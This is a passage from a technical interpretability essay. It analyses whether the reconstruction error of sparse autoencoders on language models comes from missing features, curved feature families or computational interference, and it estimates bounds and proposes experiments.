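But the pairs may not be good examples of noise. In the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M, an overlap of 0.4 is about nine standard deviations from the average for random directions, so crowding alone is an unlikely cause. Some of the pairs may be related in ways that the written descriptions missed. When a language model had to choose between a high-overlap pair and a low-overlap pair with equally dissimilar descriptions, it picked the high-overlap pair as more related 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The study also measures overlaps between latents, not the unwanted terms in the reconstruction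 error, so whether those terms recur is still unknown.

Something that fails to recur is also not necessarily noise. As Gong and colleagues acknowledge, SAE latents are partly arbitrary, so two dictionaries can divide up the same content differently.

### What can imitate an error floor

#### Rare features

A long tail of rare missing features can by itself produce an error curve that is hard to distinguish from one with a floor. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, the error from missing features falls as $N^{-\alpha}$ with the number of latents $N$. They suggest, as a highly speculative estimate, that $\alpha$ might match the exponents with which language models improve as they grow. Other researchers have put those exponents at 0.07 and 0.34. At 0.34, halving the error takes about eight times as many latents. At 0.07, it takes about 20,000 times as many, and going from 16,000 latents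 to a million, the range of widths in Gemma Scope, would remove only a quarter of the error.

#### How many features there could be

The best theoretical argument for missing features is that a model could use far more features than an SAE has latents. Hänni and colleagues prove that a single layer of $d$ neurons can evaluate small sparse logical circuits on about $d^2$ features, ignoring logarithmic factors. Activations in Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 dimensions, so $d^2$ is about 12.8 million. If the model used that many features, an SAE with 16,000 latents would have about one latent for every 780 features, and the widest Gemma Scope SAEs would have one for every 12.

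However, a limit on the number of features also makes a floor harder to explain. If there are $F$ features in all, the error from missing ones is proportional to

$$N^{-\alpha} - F^{-\alpha},$$

which falls faster as $N$ approaches $F$. With $\alpha$ = 0.07 and $F$ = 12.8 million, going from 16,000 latents to a million removes about two thirds of the error instead of a quarter. The measured curves flatten out instead. So missing features could only explain the floor if there were far more than $d^2$ of them, or if the wide SAEs failed to learn features that they had room for.

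Both are possible. The $d^2$ figure is an estimate of how many features a layer can compute with, and a network can store many more. The widest Gemma Scope SAEs are also undertrained. But Hänni and colleagues guarantee only about $d^{1.5}$ features for deep networks that correct their errors. That would be about 215,000 for Gemma 2 9B, and the widest SAEs have nearly five times as many latents.

#### Curved families

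Curved families of features can also flatten the error curve, though probably less so when feature strengths vary. In Michaud and colleagues' smallest example, an SAE trained on points on a circle kept improving until it had dozens of latents. They are unsure what would happen if a curved family had few dimensions of its own but rippled through many others.

Error from a curved family depends on where the activation lies along one curve, so products of unrelated latents shouldn't predict it. This is another reason to run the test on unseen combinations.

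### How much of the error could be interference

#### An upper bound

Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary with 16 million latents is useful for roughly bounding the error that interference could explain, because their formula gives both the dictionary's total error and its floor. The upper bound is the total error with 50 active latents minus whatever other explanations can account for.

| Step | FVU left |
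|---|---|
| Total error | 0.27 |
| Subtract the part that the formula projects wider dictionaries would remove (0.08) | 0.19 |
| Subtract what a better encoder might recover (up to 5% of the total) | 0.18 |

The encoder figure comes from Gemma Scope because nobody has reported the same experiment on this dictionary. Engels and colleagues don't say whether their 3 to 5% is relative or in percentage points of FVU. If it is in percentage points, an FVU of 0.14 to 0.16 remains.

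Up to about two thirds of the error could therefore be computational interference, but interference has to share this remainder with several other sources:

- dense and curved structure
- slightly wrong dictionary directions, which no encoder can fix
- missing features so rare that the formula counts them as part of the floor

The bound also assumes that wider dictionaries learn features and don't memorise interference. If they do memorise it, some of the 0.08 is interference too.

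The result is similar for the Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Engels and colleagues plot its total FVU but don't give the number, so this calculation uses shares of the error. As described earlier, about half of the error is nonlinear and barely responds to widening the dictionary or improving the encoder. The projected total error levels off above that half, so some of the linear error would also remain at any width. More than half of the error would therefore remain after both changes.

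If we count as missing features everything that a second SAE captures, this bound falls. Engels and colleagues trained an SAE on the nonlinear half of the error, and it left 59% of that half unexplained. If widening also removed the whole linear half, which is more than the projection allows, about 30% of the original error would remain.

Some of what the second SAE captured is probably not missing features. Still, if it had about 16,000 latents with 60 active, it should explain only about 15% of noise spread evenly over 3,584 dimensions, according to a rough calculation that is not in the paper. It explained 41% of the nonlinear half, so that half is not mostly evenly spread noise.

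#### A lower bound

The lower bound on interference's contribution is zero, because no measurement on a language model requires interference to explain it. Dense structure could produce the error floor, and missing features alone can produce nonlinear error. There is evidence that later layers weakly filter small disturbances, but it doesn't show how much noise there is to filter. Some constructions compute in superposition without any noise, as long as only one circuit runs at a time.

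Interference probably accounts for some of the error, since the small networks trained to compute in superposition all produce some. The most direct way to raise the lower bound on its share would be to predict interference from the weights. If the prediction explained 4% of the error's variance on new text and the control explained none, at least 4% of the error would consist of terms that arise as the theory describes. Researchers would still have to show that later layers don't use those terms.

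#### Transcoders

None of the studies described here reports the figures needed for a similar bound on transcoders. The bound would require a series of transcoders of different widths at the same L0, and a way to measure encoder error. Encoder error is hard to measure here because a transcoder sees only the layer's input. A search for the latents that best match the layer's output uses information the transcoder doesn't have, so it would improve the fit even if the encoder were as good as it could be.

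The bound may be higher for transcoders than for SAEs on the residual stream, because a layer's output may contain noise-cancelling terms. In the earlier example with five new features, these terms made up about two thirds of the output's squared length. One could train an SAE on the same layer's output and compare the two error curves. Error that appears in both is more likely to come from the output itself, while error found only in the transcoder is more likely to come from its failure to imitate the layer.

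### The best case for each side

Much of the error remains even with wider dictionaries and a better encoder, which supports interference as the cause. Engels and colleagues found that the size of the nonlinear part is harder to predict from the activation than the size of the linear part, which suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer missing features. Theory predicts such persistent error when a network computes with shared neurons. On this reading, most of the two thirds could be interference, and wider dictionaries would mainly memorise noise.

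The evidence for missing features is that the network appears to use the error. In the middle of GPT-2 Small, removing the error does about as much harm as a comparable disturbance, and in one grammar task the error carries the information needed for the right answer. Attempts to predict the error from products of latents recovered very little of it. In the AND layer, which computed accurately, the error was only 1/61 of the squared length, so interference would approach the upper bound only if layers were much less accurate or noise built up with depth.

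Missing features have more direct evidence behind them, but they explain the error floor less well. Training a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B with about 13 million latents (roughly $d^2$) to convergence would test this explanation. If missing features cause most of the error and there are at most $d^2$ of them, the error curve should turn sharply downwards before that width. If it stays flat, dense structure, the SAE's own mistakes and interference would become much more likely explanations.
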